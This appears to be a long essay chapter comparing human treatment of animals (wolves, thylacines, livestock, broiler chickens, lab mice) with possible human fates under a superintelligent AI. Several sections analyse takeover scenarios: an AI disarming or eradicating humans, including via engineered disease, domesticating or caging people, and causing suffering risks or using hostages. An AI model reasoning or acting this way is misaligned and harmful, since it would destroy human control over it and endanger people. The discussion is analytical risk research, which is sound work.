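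In 1995 and 1996 the US government brought 31 wolves from Canada to Yellowstone National Park. Most Americans no longer kept livestock, so the wolves threatened very few of the people who wanted them back. Nearby ranchers had opposed the plan, and in 2021 Idaho removed its limit on the number of wolves one hunter may kill. So the people whose livestock wolves could still kill had changed their minds much less than the rest of the country.

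The thylacine was a striped, dog-sized marsupial predator that by the nineteenth century lived only in Tasmania. Sheep farmers blamed it for their losses, and between 1888 and 1909 the Tasmanian government paid more than 2,000 bounties for dead thylacines. The farmers were probably wrong. Feral dogs, thieves and bad weather account for many of the losses, and in 2011 Marie Attard and colleagues modelled the animal's skull and concluded that it was suited to prey much smaller than sheep. Disease and habitat loss may also have contributed to its decline. The government protected the species in July 1936, and the last known thylacine died in a Hobart zoo 59 days later.

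People who wipe out animals that they wrongly saw as a threat can correct the mistake only if some of the species survives. Tasmania could not reintroduce thylacines as Yellowstone reintroduced wolves, because no thylacines were left anywhere else. A biotechnology company hopes to recreate the animal by editing the genes of a living relative, but The Hastings Center's *The existential possibilities for genome modification of species* calls the result of such work "at best a functional proxy" of the lost species.

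### Why the rats are still here

People have attacked rats for longer and more eagerly than they ever attacked thylacines, but rats still live in nearly every city because the last few are so hard to kill. If a city poisons 95% of its rats and the survivors double every two months, the population recovers in under nine months. Killing them all would require reaching every sewer and basement at about the same time, then inspecting every arriving truck.

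On islands, the sea keeps new animals from replacing those that are killed. Dena Spatz and colleagues counted 1,550 attempts to remove rats, goats, cats and other introduced vertebrates from 998 islands, of which 88% succeeded. On South Georgia, in the South Atlantic, helicopters dropped about 300 tonnes of poisoned bait over roughly a thousand square kilometres, and inspectors declared the island free of rodents in 2018. The purpose was to save seabirds, so people may eradicate a species because it harms something they value, even if it does not harm them.

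In 2016, New Zealand's government set a goal of removing rats, possums, stoats and the stoat's relatives from the whole country by 2050. That area is about 250 times larger than the treated part of South Georgia. The government closed the company running much of the programme in 2025, handed the work to its conservation department, and then added feral cats to the target species. Nobody yet has an affordable way to clear the large cities.

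### Gene drives and the debate in *Science*

A gene drive could remove the need to hunt down the last survivors, because the animals would spread a destructive gene themselves by breeding. Normally a gene on one of a mosquito's paired chromosomes passes to half its offspring. Scientists can add machinery that cuts the partner chromosome at the matching place, and the cell repairs the cut by copying the added gene across. Nearly all the offspring then inherit it. If 1% of a population's copies of the gene carry the drive, the share almost doubles each generation at first and passes 70% after seven generations, ignoring any harm the gene does to its carriers.

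Researchers put the gene drive inside a gene that females need but males do not, so that the population crashes. Females with one altered copy can still breed and pass it on, but females with two are sterile. Kyros Kyrou and colleagues did this in 2018 with caged *Anopheles gambiae*, one of the main mosquitoes that spread malaria in Africa. The drive reached every mosquito within 7 to 11 generations, and the caged populations died out. Wild populations are much larger and more varied, so some mosquitoes might carry a version of the gene that the drive cannot cut.

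In May 2024, participants in a workshop discussed whether anyone should use such a tool to end a species. Their paper in *Science*, *Deliberate extinction by genome modification* (Kaebnick, Collins and colleagues, 2025), concluded that doing so might be acceptable, "but only extremely rarely."

Most of the group found the case for driving the screwworm extinct compelling. It causes great suffering, releasing sterile flies is probably too expensive for most of South America, and its removal from North America did no known ecological damage. The only remaining argument against extinction is that a species may have value simply by being a species, which philosophers dispute. One member, the entomologist Maxwell Scott, develops genetically modified screwworms for eradication campaigns, so the group was not entirely disinterested.

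Malaria kills more than half a million people a year, which arguably makes the case against *Anopheles gambiae* even stronger. Kaebnick and colleagues still did not endorse the mosquito's extinction, because the harm comes from the parasite it carries. Bed nets, vaccines and perhaps a gene drive that leaves the mosquito alive but unable to carry malaria could be enough. The group also rejected using a gene drive against rats on islands if it posed more than a negligible risk of wiping out rats worldwide.

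They argue for the least destructive remedy that removes the threat, which would spare the mosquito because it can be made harmless without being eradicated. But they also admit that people may be readier to eradicate some species than others because they dislike parasites or animals that seem lowly. Such judgements can go badly wrong, as they did with the thylacine.

### Would a disarmed humanity be a target?

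Suppose a superintelligent AI has taken control, and people have lost their weapons and any power to shut it down. Safety would give the AI a reason to want them all dead only if it saw them as a serious threat that it could contain only by killing everyone.

One argument that a superintelligent AI would deliberately eradicate humans is that people could build another superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares have argued that a rival with different goals is the one thing humans could make that might really endanger the AI. Unlike any animal that humans have eradicated, people would also have the knowledge and motive to try again. An AI planning for thousands of years might reason, as Zhdanov did about smallpox, that one large campaign would take fewer resources than guarding against the threat forever. Hunting down the last survivors with guns would be hard, but an engineered disease could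 spread to many of them by itself, much as a gene drive spreads through a population.

The opposing argument is that an AI could remove the threat people pose by disarming them, without killing them, just as malaria can be eliminated without eliminating mosquitoes. Training an advanced AI takes large numbers of specialised chips, which come from a few factories, and data centres that use as much electricity as a city. Watching those places would be far easier than watching every person. The screwworm came back because governments changed, budgets shrank and officials forgot why the barrier was there. An AI need not forget, so it would have less reason than people do to believe that only complete eradication will last.

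The opposing case seems stronger on safety, at least once people really are disarmed. Better algorithms could weaken it by making a dangerous AI possible on a few ordinary computers, because the superintelligent AI would then have to watch almost everyone. It also matters whether the AI sees any value in people. Kaebnick and colleagues looked for an alternative to wiping out the mosquito because they thought a species was worth some trouble to keep. An indifferent AI would compare only the effort and resources each option required, and guarding people would require some even if it were easy. It could also store human DNA sequences in case they were ever useful, much as governments have kept smallpox, and still let every person die.

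The danger to people would be greater before they were disarmed, while they could still cut the AI's power or bomb its data centres. They would threaten the AI as wolves threaten a poor farmer's sheep, and an AI in a hurry might not look for the least harmful way to stop them. It would also have to judge how dangerous people were from incomplete evidence, as the Tasmanian farmers did. If it overestimated the threat and killed everyone, there would be no surviving population from which to reintroduce humans, as there was in Canada for wolves.

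## Domesticated species: large numbers, little autonomy

The world has about 1.5 billion cattle, far more than any wild animal of comparable size. Cattle, sheep, pigs and chickens are numerous because people find them useful, but people decide where they live, whether they breed and when they die. Some writers think that under a far more capable AI, humans would be more likely to end up like this than to die out, and a few think it might not be a bad life.

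Domestication is a lasting genetic change in a population whose breeding, care and feeding people control. Taming changes only the individual animal, which learns not to fear people but does not pass this on to its young. *The Australian dingo* gives Asia's working elephants as an example of taming, because people have traditionally caught them wild and trained them. Captivity means only that people confine the animal. Zoos often choose mates so that a captive population changes as little as possible genetically.

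Biologists disagree about whether the definition of domestication should include human control. *A universally applicable definition for domestication* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2025) states that 76% to 83% of dogs live outside anyone's direct control. It calls a population domestic if it has become so adapted to human surroundings that it can no longer sustain itself anywhere else. Bedbugs meet this definition, but horses do not, because they can live in wild herds.

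Kohl (2025), in *Domestication is adaptive evolution in response to human use*, objects that a species could then become domestic without evolving, just because people had destroyed its old habitat. Kohl would reserve the word "domestic" for populations that evolve to supply more of something people use. This is closer to what most people mean by a domestic animal, but Lord and colleagues are right that dependence can arise without anyone planning it.

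### How animals became domestic

The archaeologist Melinda Zeder described three routes into domestication. In one, the commensal route, animals came to human settlements for food. Wolves probably scavenged around hunters' camps, where the least fearful got the most food and had the most young. Chickens descend from junglefowl that were drawn to rice fields, and according to Lord and colleagues, more than 500 years passed before people regularly ate them.

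On the prey route, hunters gradually began to manage the herds they hunted. People domesticated sheep, goats and cattle this way around 10,000 years ago. At Ganj Dareh, a village site of about that age in western Iran, Zeder and Brian Hesse found that people had killed most male goats young and kept females into adulthood. Herders do this because a herd needs few males, whereas hunters usually target large adults.

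On the directed route, people who already kept livestock set out to domesticate another species, such as mink for fur. This was the only route on which people intended domestication from the start.

### Changes in behaviour, body and brain

Domestic animals are calmer around people than their wild relatives. Many also have white patches, floppy ears, shorter snouts and smaller brains, a set of traits that biologists call the domestication syndrome. Ana Balcarcel and colleagues (2021) found that domestic cattle have brains about a quarter smaller, for their body size, than those of aurochs, their wild ancestors. Fighting bulls, which breeders select for aggression, have larger brains than dairy cattle, which people handle every day. A smaller brain suits a life in which people provide food and keep predators away, but it does not make an animal worse at everything. Dogs, for example, follow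 a pointing finger better than wolves do.

The best-known evidence for the syndrome comes from an experiment that the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began in 1959. His team bred farmed silver foxes, choosing parents only for their tameness. *The domestication of the larynx* recounts that within six generations some foxes wagged their tails, and some had floppy ears, curly tails and white spots, though the team had not selected for any of these traits. One explanation is that selection for tameness alters the neural crest, a group of cells in the embryo that helps form the adrenal glands, coat pigment and parts of the face.

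But the foxes came from Canadian fur-farm stock that, according to *Being a Dog*, breeders had already selected for docility over more than 50 generations. Lord and other critics argued that the founding foxes already had the supposedly new traits, and that there were so few of them that chance could have made those traits common. Zeder replied that finding the syndrome in farmed foxes hardly proves that it does not exist.

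Researchers have since repeated the experiment with wild-caught rats, and selecting for tameness alone again changed their behaviour and body chemistry. Tameness therefore seems to be linked to other changes. *The neural crest cell hypothesis* notes that the same traits change in different directions in different species, so it is more doubtful that all domestic animals share a single set of changes.

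### The numbers

Besides the cattle, there are more than a billion sheep, about as many goats, and nearly a billion pigs. *The broiler chicken as a signal of a human reconfigured biosphere* estimates that 22.7 billion chickens are alive at any one time, about fifteen times the number of red-billed queleas, the most common wild bird.

Biologists also compare species by biomass, the combined weight of all their members. *The global biomass of wild mammals* (Greenspoon, Krieger et al., 2023) estimates that livestock weigh about 630 million tonnes, humans 390 million, wild marine mammals 40 million and wild land mammals 20 million. By these figures, livestock outweigh all wild mammals by more than ten to one.

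The figures for wild mammals are rough, since nobody has counted most species. Estimates range from 13 to 38 million tonnes on land and from 20 to 80 million at sea, but even at the top of both ranges, livestock would weigh five times as much as wild mammals. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) reached a similar result for mammals by measuring carbon, and found that poultry together weigh about three times as much as wild birds. The bird comparison is less certain, because it rests on two methods that put wild birds at 5 million and 24 million tonnes.

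The imbalance is recent. Wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in 1850, according to the Weizmann Institute of Science's *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025), and Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world’s mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025) gives about the same figure for people and their livestock combined. Since then, the total weight of wild mammals has fallen to about 60 million tonnes, while that of people and domesticated animals has risen to more than a billion tonnes.

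### Was domestication a bargain?

The American science writer Stephen Budiansky drew a moral from this success in *The Covenant of the Wild* (1992), subtitled *Why Animals Chose Domestication*. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. After the last Ice Age, some animals began to live near people because they found food there and protection from predators.
2. These animals left more descendants than their relatives that stayed wild, so natural selection did much of the work of domesticating them.
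3. People also did better, since they gained meat, milk, wool and labour.
4. An arrangement that leaves both sides better off is a bargain and not a conquest. Keeping farm animals is therefore not wrong in itself, though it obliges people to look after them.

The claim that animals came to people fits dogs and chickens better than cattle and goats, whose ancestors people hunted and then herded. The human gains are also less certain than they look. Lord and colleagues note that early farming worsened people's teeth, and that measles probably came from the cattle virus rinderpest. But today's herds and human population could hardly exist without each other, so the claim that both sides gained in numbers is sound.

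The claim that this amounted to a bargain is much weaker. "Chose" here means only that selection favoured the bolder animals. A wolf that ate scraps by a fire could not have agreed to anything on behalf of its descendants. Budiansky could answer that children don't consent to their upbringing either, and that we judge it by how well it serves them. That answer is fair, but it means giving up the idea of a contract and looking at how the animals live.

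The benefit also goes to the species, which feels nothing, while the harm falls on individual animals. The Victorian essayist Leslie Stephen joked that nobody has a stronger interest in the demand for bacon than the pig. Henry Salt, an early campaigner for animal rights, replied that an animal has to exist before anything can be good or bad for it, so a farmer does a pig no favour by breeding it. Even if Salt is wrong and a happy life benefits the animal that lives it, animals on intensive farms often don't have happy lives. Population figures don't show this, because they count miserable and contented chickens equally.

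People also control breeding, so they can later change how they use the animals, which have no say. The first people to keep chickens did not eat them. Later breeders produced broilers, the chickens raised for meat, which grow so fast that they reproduce badly unless farmers carefully manage their feed. Dog breeders have likewise produced breeds that rarely bear healthy pups without a vet. Animals bred to depend on people lose the ability to leave, which would otherwise limit what their keepers could do to them.

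### Dogs, cattle and horses

Dogs are the strongest case for domestication as a good bargain for the animals. They descend from wolves that began living with people at least 15,000 years ago. Between 700 million and a billion dogs are alive now, compared with perhaps a quarter of a million wolves, which people were still poisoning in the last century. The typical dog's life supports the case less well, because most dogs are strays or village dogs. Manabi Paul and colleagues (2016) followed 364 street pups in West Bengal and found that only 19% survived to breeding age. People contributed to most of the deaths.

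The aurochs, the wild ancestor of cattle, once ranged from western Europe to East Asia. As farms spread, people hunted it and gave its grazing land to cattle, which also infected it with their diseases. Polish kings protected the last herd with gamekeepers, but inspectors counted only 38 animals in 1564, and the last one died in 1627. Domesticated cattle plainly did better than the aurochs, but partly because people and their cattle had made it impossible to survive in the wild. Domestication was therefore a less generous offer than it would have been if people had left the aurochs a way to live without them.

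Horses show what happens to a domesticated species when people no longer need it. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915, and growing their feed took roughly a quarter of the country's harvested cropland. By 1960, after tractors, trucks and cars had replaced them, about three million were left. Some went to slaughter, and in the 1920s a company in Illinois began canning western range horses as dog food.

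The population fell by just under 5% a year. If a working horse lasted about 15 years, farmers had to replace nearly 7% of their animals every year to keep the number steady, so breeding fewer foals could account for almost the whole decline without any killing. People did not dislike horses any more than before. Horse numbers later recovered to several million, mainly because Americans enjoy riding.

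The economist Wassily Leontief compared human workers to these horses in 1983 and warned that machines might reduce the need for people in the same way. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee answered in 2015 that people, unlike horses, can vote and own the machines. Their answer holds as long as people keep those powers, which a superintelligent AI might take from them.

### A domestication of humans by AI

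In *Will You Be AI's Pet?*, a public lecture at Gresham College in London, the computer scientist Matt Jones (2026) began with his own two dogs, which eat well and get good medical care without working, though he decides nearly everything about their surroundings. He then imagined human lives modelled on those of different pets. In a "Dog AI Life", AI orders the groceries, detects illness before symptoms appear and arranges company. Jones counts the safety and the end of scarcity as real benefits. The drawback is that people provide less for themselves and make fewer choices, so they grow more dependent.

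In a "Cat AI Life", people can refuse AI's help, as a cat can leave through a cat flap. In a "Fish AI Life", AI controls the whole environment, and people stay healthy only as long as nothing goes wrong with it.

Jones sees an early form of this in sensors that track old people's movements at home and call for help when they fall. His team at Swansea University instead gave older residents their own household data to interpret, in playful forms such as heat maps and AI-written stories. He calls the general aim "human re-wilding", meaning leaving people free to choose even when they choose inefficiently. By June, in *Forging Better Futures*, he was asking whether the story of AI as an overlord had become a distraction from more ordinary changes.

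Jones describes dependence, which can grow within one lifetime and needs no genetic change. Whether an AI could domesticate people in the strict sense depends partly on the definition. Lord and colleagues reserve the word for other species adapting to humans, but Purugganan (2022), in *What is domestication?*, also applies it to insects that farm, so an AI could count as a domesticator too. Unless it edited genes directly, the AI would have to control which people had children, and six generations, as in Belyaev's fox experiment, would take about 150 years in humans.

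Dependence would come much sooner. Most people already could not feed themselves without farms, power grids and trucks. If AI ran all of these and people forgot how to run them, humans could not sustain themselves outside an environment that AI maintained. That is very close to the test Lord and colleagues use for a domestic animal, and humans could meet it without any genetic change, as Kohl complained.

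*The Big AI Risk We're Not Talking About*, from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, presents AI domesticating humans as more likely than AI wiping them out. On this view, an AI that wanted to survive would see that it needed people to pay server bills, repair cables chewed by squirrels and fix cooling fans. People would also fight back if it tried to kill them, so it would do better to reward those who served it. Most people would gain from personal tutors, better medicine and safer transport, but automated records would shut an underclass out of banks and flights.

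This argument gives an AI a reason to keep people only while it cannot do their work itself. In 1910 American farmers depended on horses at least as much as data centres now depend on technicians, but by 1960 they hardly needed them. Robots that could lay cable and change fans would replace the technicians as tractors replaced the horses. If the AI had disarmed people by then, it would also have less to fear from them. Owners kept the remaining horses in 1960 because they were fond of them or still had some work for them, but an indifferent AI with capable robots would have neither reason to keep people.

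## Factory farming and outcomes worse than extinction

An AI that had a use for people would have a reason to keep them alive, but not necessarily to treat them well. Chickens are useful to humans, yet most spend their lives in crowded barns, and those raised for meat are slaughtered within weeks. Factory farming means raising animals at high density in confinement, at the lowest cost per unit of product. It spread because it made meat and eggs cheap, and it did not require anyone to wish the animals harm.

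### How farms became factories

Chicken meat was a by-product of egg farming until about a century ago (Siegel 2023, *Broiler genetics and the future outlook*). In the 1920s, farmers and scientists learned that vitamin D in the feed could replace sunlight, so flocks could live indoors all year, safe from foxes and cold. The "Chicken of Tomorrow" contest, launched in 1945, rewarded breeders for meatier birds. Breeders crossed the winning lines to make the first commercial hybrids (*Impacts of genetic selection on satellite cell function in poultry*).

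Around 1950, scientists found that small doses of antibiotics made animals grow faster. The drugs also held back infections that would otherwise spread through crowded barns. In *Income Disparities and the Global Distribution of Intensively Farmed Chicken and Pigs*, Gilbert, Conchedda and colleagues (2015) cite an estimate that livestock consumed about 63,000 tonnes of antibiotics in 2010 and warn that such heavy use breeds resistant bacteria.

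According to the National Chicken Council's *1925 to Present*, the average American chicken raised for meat in 1925 took 112 days to reach 2.5 pounds and ate 4.7 pounds of feed for each pound it gained. In 2024 it took 47 days to reach 6.6 pounds and ate 1.7 pounds of feed per pound gained. Some of the early changes were good for the birds. The share that died before slaughter fell from 18% in 1925 to under 4% in 2012, although it has since risen to nearly 6%.

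Competition makes it hard for a farmer to return to slower-growing chickens. *Artificial selection for improved energy efficiency is reaching its limits* estimates that a bird that took 56 days to reach 2.2 kilograms, instead of about 35, would need 27% more energy from its feed. Feed makes up roughly two-thirds of the cost of raising a chicken, so the total cost would rise by about 18%, before counting three more weeks of barn space. A farmer who made this change alone would need buyers willing to pay more.

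Buyers rarely see how farm animals live. Gilbert and colleagues point out that Belgium and the Netherlands have some of the world's highest densities of chickens and pigs, yet travellers hardly notice them because they are kept indoors. This makes it easier for people not to think about the animals they eat.

### The life of a broiler chicken

Researchers at the University of Alberta raised three strains of broiler chickens side by side on the same modern feed to measure how much breeding had changed them. Breeders had stopped selecting one strain in 1957 and another in 1978, and the third was a commercial strain from 2005. At 42 days the 1957 birds weighed about 0.6 kilograms, the 1978 birds 1.2 and the 2005 birds 2.8. In its sixth week a 2005 bird gained about 100 grams a day, nearly five times as much as a 1957 bird.

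A fast-growing broiler on a Danish farm begins life in an incubator and never meets its mother. The chick weighs about 44 grams. Hatchery staff sort the chicks and pack them into crates for the drive to the farm. *Welfare of broilers on farm* (Nielsen, Alvarez and colleagues, 2023), an assessment for the European Food Safety Authority, lists hunger, thirst, cold and handling among the main welfare problems of the first three days.

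The chick starts with plenty of room but soon outgrows it. AL-Saeedi, Thøfner and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of broiler strain and stocking density on causes of death*, studied Danish flocks that reached 41 kilograms of bird per square metre at slaughter, after 34 days. A bird gaining 62 grams a day would then weigh about 2.1 kilograms, so nearly 20 birds would share each square metre, with about 500 square centimetres each, less than a sheet of A4 paper. EU law allows up to 42 kilograms per square metre on farms that meet certain conditions, and higher densities usually pay better, according to *Slow-growing broilers are healthier and express more behavioural indicators of positive welfare*.

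Nielsen and colleagues recommend at most 11 kilograms per square metre, or about five birds of this size. They judge that above that density, foot sores increase and birds lack the space to walk and behave normally. They also recommend limiting growth to 50 grams a day. According to *Impact of Growth Rate on the Welfare of Broilers*, rapid growth is one of the main risk factors for poor walking. Lame birds spend more time sitting on the litter, which damages their skin when it is wet and dirty.

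AL-Saeedi and colleagues examined 2,508 birds that had died on the farms after their first week and found signs of circulatory collapse in 81%. However, only about 2% of each flock died in that period. A slower-growing strain died about as often but lived a week longer, so its risk per day was somewhat lower. In the Netherlands, *Broiler flocks in production systems with slower-growing breeds and reduced stocking density* found lower mortality and fewer antibiotic treatments. Death rates are a poor guide to welfare, because a bird can be in pain for two weeks and still reach the slaughterhouse.

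Chickens can live for many years, but at about 34 days old a broiler is caught by workers or a machine and crated for the slaughterhouse. There, gas or an electric current normally stuns it before a blade cuts its neck. The broiler's parents live longer, but farmers restrict their feed to keep them fertile, and Nielsen and colleagues list prolonged hunger as a result.

### How many animals live this way

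People slaughtered 87.9 billion land animals for food in 2024, about 1.6 billion (1.85%) more than in 2023, according to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026). Faunalytics, a research group that works for animal advocates, takes its figures from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). Some countries report late or not at all, and the FAO's own estimates can be wrong. Its figures for Bangladesh once included more egg-laying hens than chickens in total. The slaughter total also omits the billions of male chicks that hatcheries kill at birth because they cannot lay eggs and grow too slowly to be worth raising for meat.

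The FAO records fish by weight, so researchers estimate their number by dividing the tonnage of each species by the likely weight of one fish at slaughter. Ten thousand tonnes is 10 million fish if each weighs a kilogram, but 40 million if each weighs 250 grams. Fishcount's *Numbers of farmed fish slaughtered each year* puts the total for 2022 at 130 billion, with a range of 86 to 180 billion. Ritchie, Rosado and Roser (2023), in *Animal Welfare*, also give a lower estimate of 77 billion. Most farmed fish are not stunned and die by suffocating in air or in icy water.

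The share of animals in factory farms is even less certain. Researchers estimate about 99% for the United States by combining the farm census with official size thresholds for confined operations. Our World in Data's *How many animals are factory-farmed?* (2023) notes that these thresholds don't account for how much space each animal has. The usual global figure, 74% of farmed land animals, comes from *Global Farmed & Factory Farmed Animals Estimates* (Anthis and Anthis, 2019), which warns that the figure relies heavily on a Worldwatch Institute estimate whose method is unclear. The paper also counts nearly all farmed fish as factory-farmed, which raises the overall share above 90%.

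The 74% is a share of the animals alive at one moment. The share among animals slaughtered in a year should be higher, because a barn can produce several flocks of broilers while a cow in a field is still growing. World Animal Protection's *Factory Farming* (2025) estimates that factory farms produced 76 billion animals in 2020. If these were all land animals, they would equal 86% of the 2024 total, and a higher share of the smaller 2020 total. The estimate comes from a campaign group, but Gilbert and colleagues' data on chickens from 86 countries make a high share plausible. They found that where income was above about $10,000 per person, most chickens lived on intensive farms.

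### Reforms and setbacks

Reform is easier when competitors have to change too. Dutch supermarkets now sell fresh chicken only from slower-growing breeds, so none can undercut the others with a cheaper bird. California bans the sale of eggs and pork from tightly confined animals, no matter where the farm is. In June 2025 the US Supreme Court declined to hear a pork industry challenge to that law, but nine days later the Justice Department sued the state, arguing that its egg rules raised prices nationwide. That December the British government published a strategy to end the use of the remaining cages for laying hens in England, along with crates in which nursing sows cannot turn round.

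The main European campaign for broilers asks companies to accept at most 30 kilograms of birds per square metre and to use slower-growing birds, according to *Slower growth, indoor environmental enrichment, or covered veranda access*. That is almost three times the 11 kilograms that Nielsen and colleagues recommend. European farm groups called the 11-kilogram limit the "most shocking" of the proposals and said it would mean 72% fewer birds per barn, according to FeedNavigator's *EU farming organizations aghast at EFSA broiler and hen welfare recommendations* (2023). The 72% corresponds to a drop from 39 kilograms. With the same barn and loan, the building cost per bird would be about three and a half times as high.

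### Can survival be worse than extinction?

When a vet puts down a dog in incurable pain, the owner usually believes that living on would be worse for the dog than dying. If a whole life is that bad, it seems to follow that it would have been better for it never to have started. Farmers hatch broilers only because people want the meat, and would stop if demand disappeared, much as American farmers stopped breeding horses. So the alternative to a broiler's life is usually no bird at all, and if its life contains more suffering than good, every additional bird makes the world worse. The same reasoning implies that a future in which billions of people lived in such conditions would be worse than human extinction.

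The argument depends on whether farmed animals' pain outweighs their pleasure, and nobody has an instrument to measure either. Suppose a bird's pleasures are worth 5 units and its pains 8. A barn of 20,000 such birds then adds 60,000 units of net suffering, and a second barn doubles that. If the pleasures were worth 9, each barn would instead add 20,000 units of net pleasure.

Researchers have indirect evidence of what broilers feel. In an experiment published in 2000, lame broilers ate more of a feed containing a painkiller than healthy birds did, which suggests that lameness hurts. The Welfare Footprint Project, which estimates how long farm animals spend in pain, calculated that slower-growing breeds and better conditions would spare each broiler at least 33 hours of "disabling" pain. Such work can show which of two barns is worse, but not whether life in either is worth living, because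 nobody knows how many hours of dozing or pecking make up for an hour of severe pain. The long list of problems compiled by Nielsen and colleagues can't show this either, because they assessed only harms.

The agricultural economist Bailey Norwood tried to rate the whole life of each kind of farm animal on a scale from −10 to 10. He gave caged laying hens −8 and broilers +3. Others who judge the same conditions think the broiler's score should be well below zero. The argument is therefore stronger for caged hens than for broilers, and "factory farming" covers lives of quite different quality.

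Thomas Nagel argued in 1970 that experience itself has positive value, so life can be worth living even when its bad elements outweigh the good ones. But enough suffering could still outweigh the value of being alive. A more practical objection is that survivors can sometimes escape, as people did when they overthrew slavery in many places, while an extinct species cannot come back. This objection is weaker if the captor is a superintelligence that plans for the long term and never loses control by accident.

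Even if both objections are right, some lives could be worse than none. But the objections give good reason not to assume that people would have such lives in every unfree or impoverished future.

### What would an AI farm people for?

Farmers raise chickens for meat because that is still the cheapest way to produce it. Companies have grown chicken cells in tanks, but at much higher cost. An AI would have a similar reason to farm people only if it wanted something that living people could supply with fewer resources than any machine.

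Muscle power would be a poor reason for a superintelligent AI to keep humans. A labourer can sustain about 75 watts of useful work, or 0.6 kilowatt-hours over eight hours, which is about ten cents' worth of electricity. The labourer's food for the day, about 3,000 kilocalories, contains 3.5 kilowatt-hours, and a power station that burned it at 40% efficiency would produce more than twice as much useful energy as the labourer. Human thought would also be a poor reason, since a superintelligence would by definition be far better at nearly every kind of thinking, and a person takes about 18 years to raise. Yudkowsky and Soares argue more generally that, for almost any goal an AI might have, people would not be the most efficient means of achieving it.

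This seems right for goals that have nothing to do with people, but if a goal refers to people, machines may not count as substitutes. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a chatbot called Mink whose makers train it to delight its users. In the simplest version, a powerful Mink might best achieve its goal by breeding humans to express delight and keeping them in cheap cages. They think the real result of training would be stranger, and that Mink would probably end up preferring artificial conversation partners to people. Their reasoning is plausible but hard to check. The cages are the closest thing to a factory farm in the arguments about AI. An AI that wanted only the outward signs of happiness would care as little about the rest of a person's life as breeders who wanted breast meat cared about the lameness of their birds.

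### Other uses for minds

David Althaus and Lukas Gloor used the term "s-risk" in 2016 for a risk of suffering far greater than all that has occurred on Earth. Gloor, Brian Tomasik and Tobias Baumann have argued that an AI with no use for human bodies might still use minds, including ones it created. Baumann treats factory farming as a small-scale model of how the pursuit of efficiency could cause such suffering as a side effect.

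To predict how people would behave, an AI might simulate them in such detail that the simulations could feel, and then delete the simulations. Nick Bostrom calls this "mind crime". It is less likely if cruder models work well enough, as they do when airlines forecast how many passengers will miss a flight without simulating anybody's mind.

An AI might also run enormous numbers of worker programs that learned from something like pain. A program could perhaps be designed to correct its errors without feeling anything, but nobody knows which designs feel. Breeders of broiler chickens selected for growth and left the leg pain in place because no buyer was paying them to remove it. An indifferent AI that selected programs for output would have no more reason to check whether they suffered. Software is also easy to copy, so there could be far more of these programs than there are animals on any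 farm.

An AI might also threaten to hurt people to force concessions from a rival that cared about them. The AI would then want the suffering itself, so a painless substitute would work only if it fooled the rival. This resembles hostage-taking more than farming, and it requires two powerful parties in conflict.

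## Animals kept for research, company and display

An AI with capable robots would not need human labour, but it might still keep people because it found them interesting or was fond of them. People keep many animals for similar reasons. Scientists keep mice to study, families keep dogs for company, and zoos keep giraffes for visitors to look at. Some of these animals live longer and more comfortably than their wild relatives, but their keepers decide, largely to suit themselves, how many of them there are, what they are like and where they may go.

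### Laboratory animals

Most countries publish no figures on the animals their scientists use. Katy Taylor and Laura Rego Alvarez gathered statistics from 37 countries for 2015 and estimated the numbers for 142 others from how much research those countries published. They put the world total at about 192 million animals, including those killed for their tissues. That is roughly one for every 450 land animals people now slaughter for food.

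Newer official counts are hard to compare because governments count different things. The European Commission's *Summary report on statistical information on the use of animals* (2026) gives 7.97 million animals for the EU and Norway in 2023, nearly 10% fewer than in 2018. Almost half were mice. Great Britain counts procedures, so an animal used twice appears twice. The Home Office's *Annual Statistics of Scientific Procedures on Living Animals, Great Britain 2025* (2026) records 2.54 million procedures, the fewest under a 1986 law. The American count for 2019 was only 797,546, but it omits most mice, rats and fish, according to Speaking of Research's *2019 US Animal Use Statistics* (2021). Canada's total rose from about 2 million in 1985 to about 3.7 million in 2024, according to Faunalytics' *How Many Animals Are Used In Research?*.

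Laboratories also breed many animals that they never experiment on. *EU-wide animal research statistics, 2022* (Hobson, 2024) reports 9.57 million of these in the EU and Norway in 2022, slightly more than the 9.24 million that scientists used. Some were breeding stock or supplied tissue. Others were the wrong sex for the experiment, or were extras bred to be sure of having enough.

Researchers also decide what the animals are like. Differences between individuals make experimental results less clear, so breeders mate mice brother to sister for many generations, until the mice in a strain are almost genetically identical. Other strains carry altered genes that give them cancer or something like Alzheimer's disease. Creating and breeding genetically altered animals made up 48% of British animal procedures in 2025. Wild mice would be of little use for most of this work because their ancestry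 and infections are unknown.

In 1959 the British scientists William Russell and Rex Burch proposed three rules for animal research, known as the three Rs. Replacement means using a method without animals wherever one will do. Reduction means using the fewest animals that can answer the question, and refinement means changing procedures and housing so that the animals suffer less. Many countries have written the rules into law. According to the European Commission's *Union overview on the implementation of Directive 2010/63/EU* (2024), officials may approve a project only if it follows the three Rs and its expected benefits outweigh the expected harm.

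A researcher who cared only about results would still follow some of these rules, because using more animals than necessary wastes money and stress can distort the data. But that researcher would have no reason to pay for a painkiller that didn't affect the findings. The requirement to give one anyway comes from concern for the animals. It has not ended the worst experiments, and just under 9% of animal uses in the EU and Norway were still classified as severe in 2023.

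### When a better source of data appears

From the 1930s to the 1960s, laboratories tested for pregnancy by injecting a woman's urine into a female African clawed frog, which laid eggs within about a day if the woman was pregnant. Hospitals kept colonies of the frogs for these tests until manufacturers developed kits that gave the result in a glass tube. Biologists still use the frogs because their large eggs are convenient for studying how embryos develop. European laboratories used more than 9,000 clawed frogs in 2023.

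Laboratories are now replacing rabbits in a similar role. Injected medicines sometimes contain contaminants that cause fever, and for decades technicians checked for them by injecting samples into rabbits and taking the rabbits' temperature. A newer test exposes human blood cells to the sample and measures the signalling proteins the cells release. The body that sets European standards for medicines removed the rabbit test from all its standards in July 2025. The number of animals used in the EU and Norway to test for such contaminants had already fallen by 40% in five years.

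The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Replacing animals in science* (2025) sets out the British government's aims to stop using animals to test for skin and eye irritation by the end of 2026, and to replace the test for the strength of botulinum toxin, the active ingredient of Botox, by the end of 2027. In the botulinum test, technicians inject up to 100 mice to find the dose that kills half of them.

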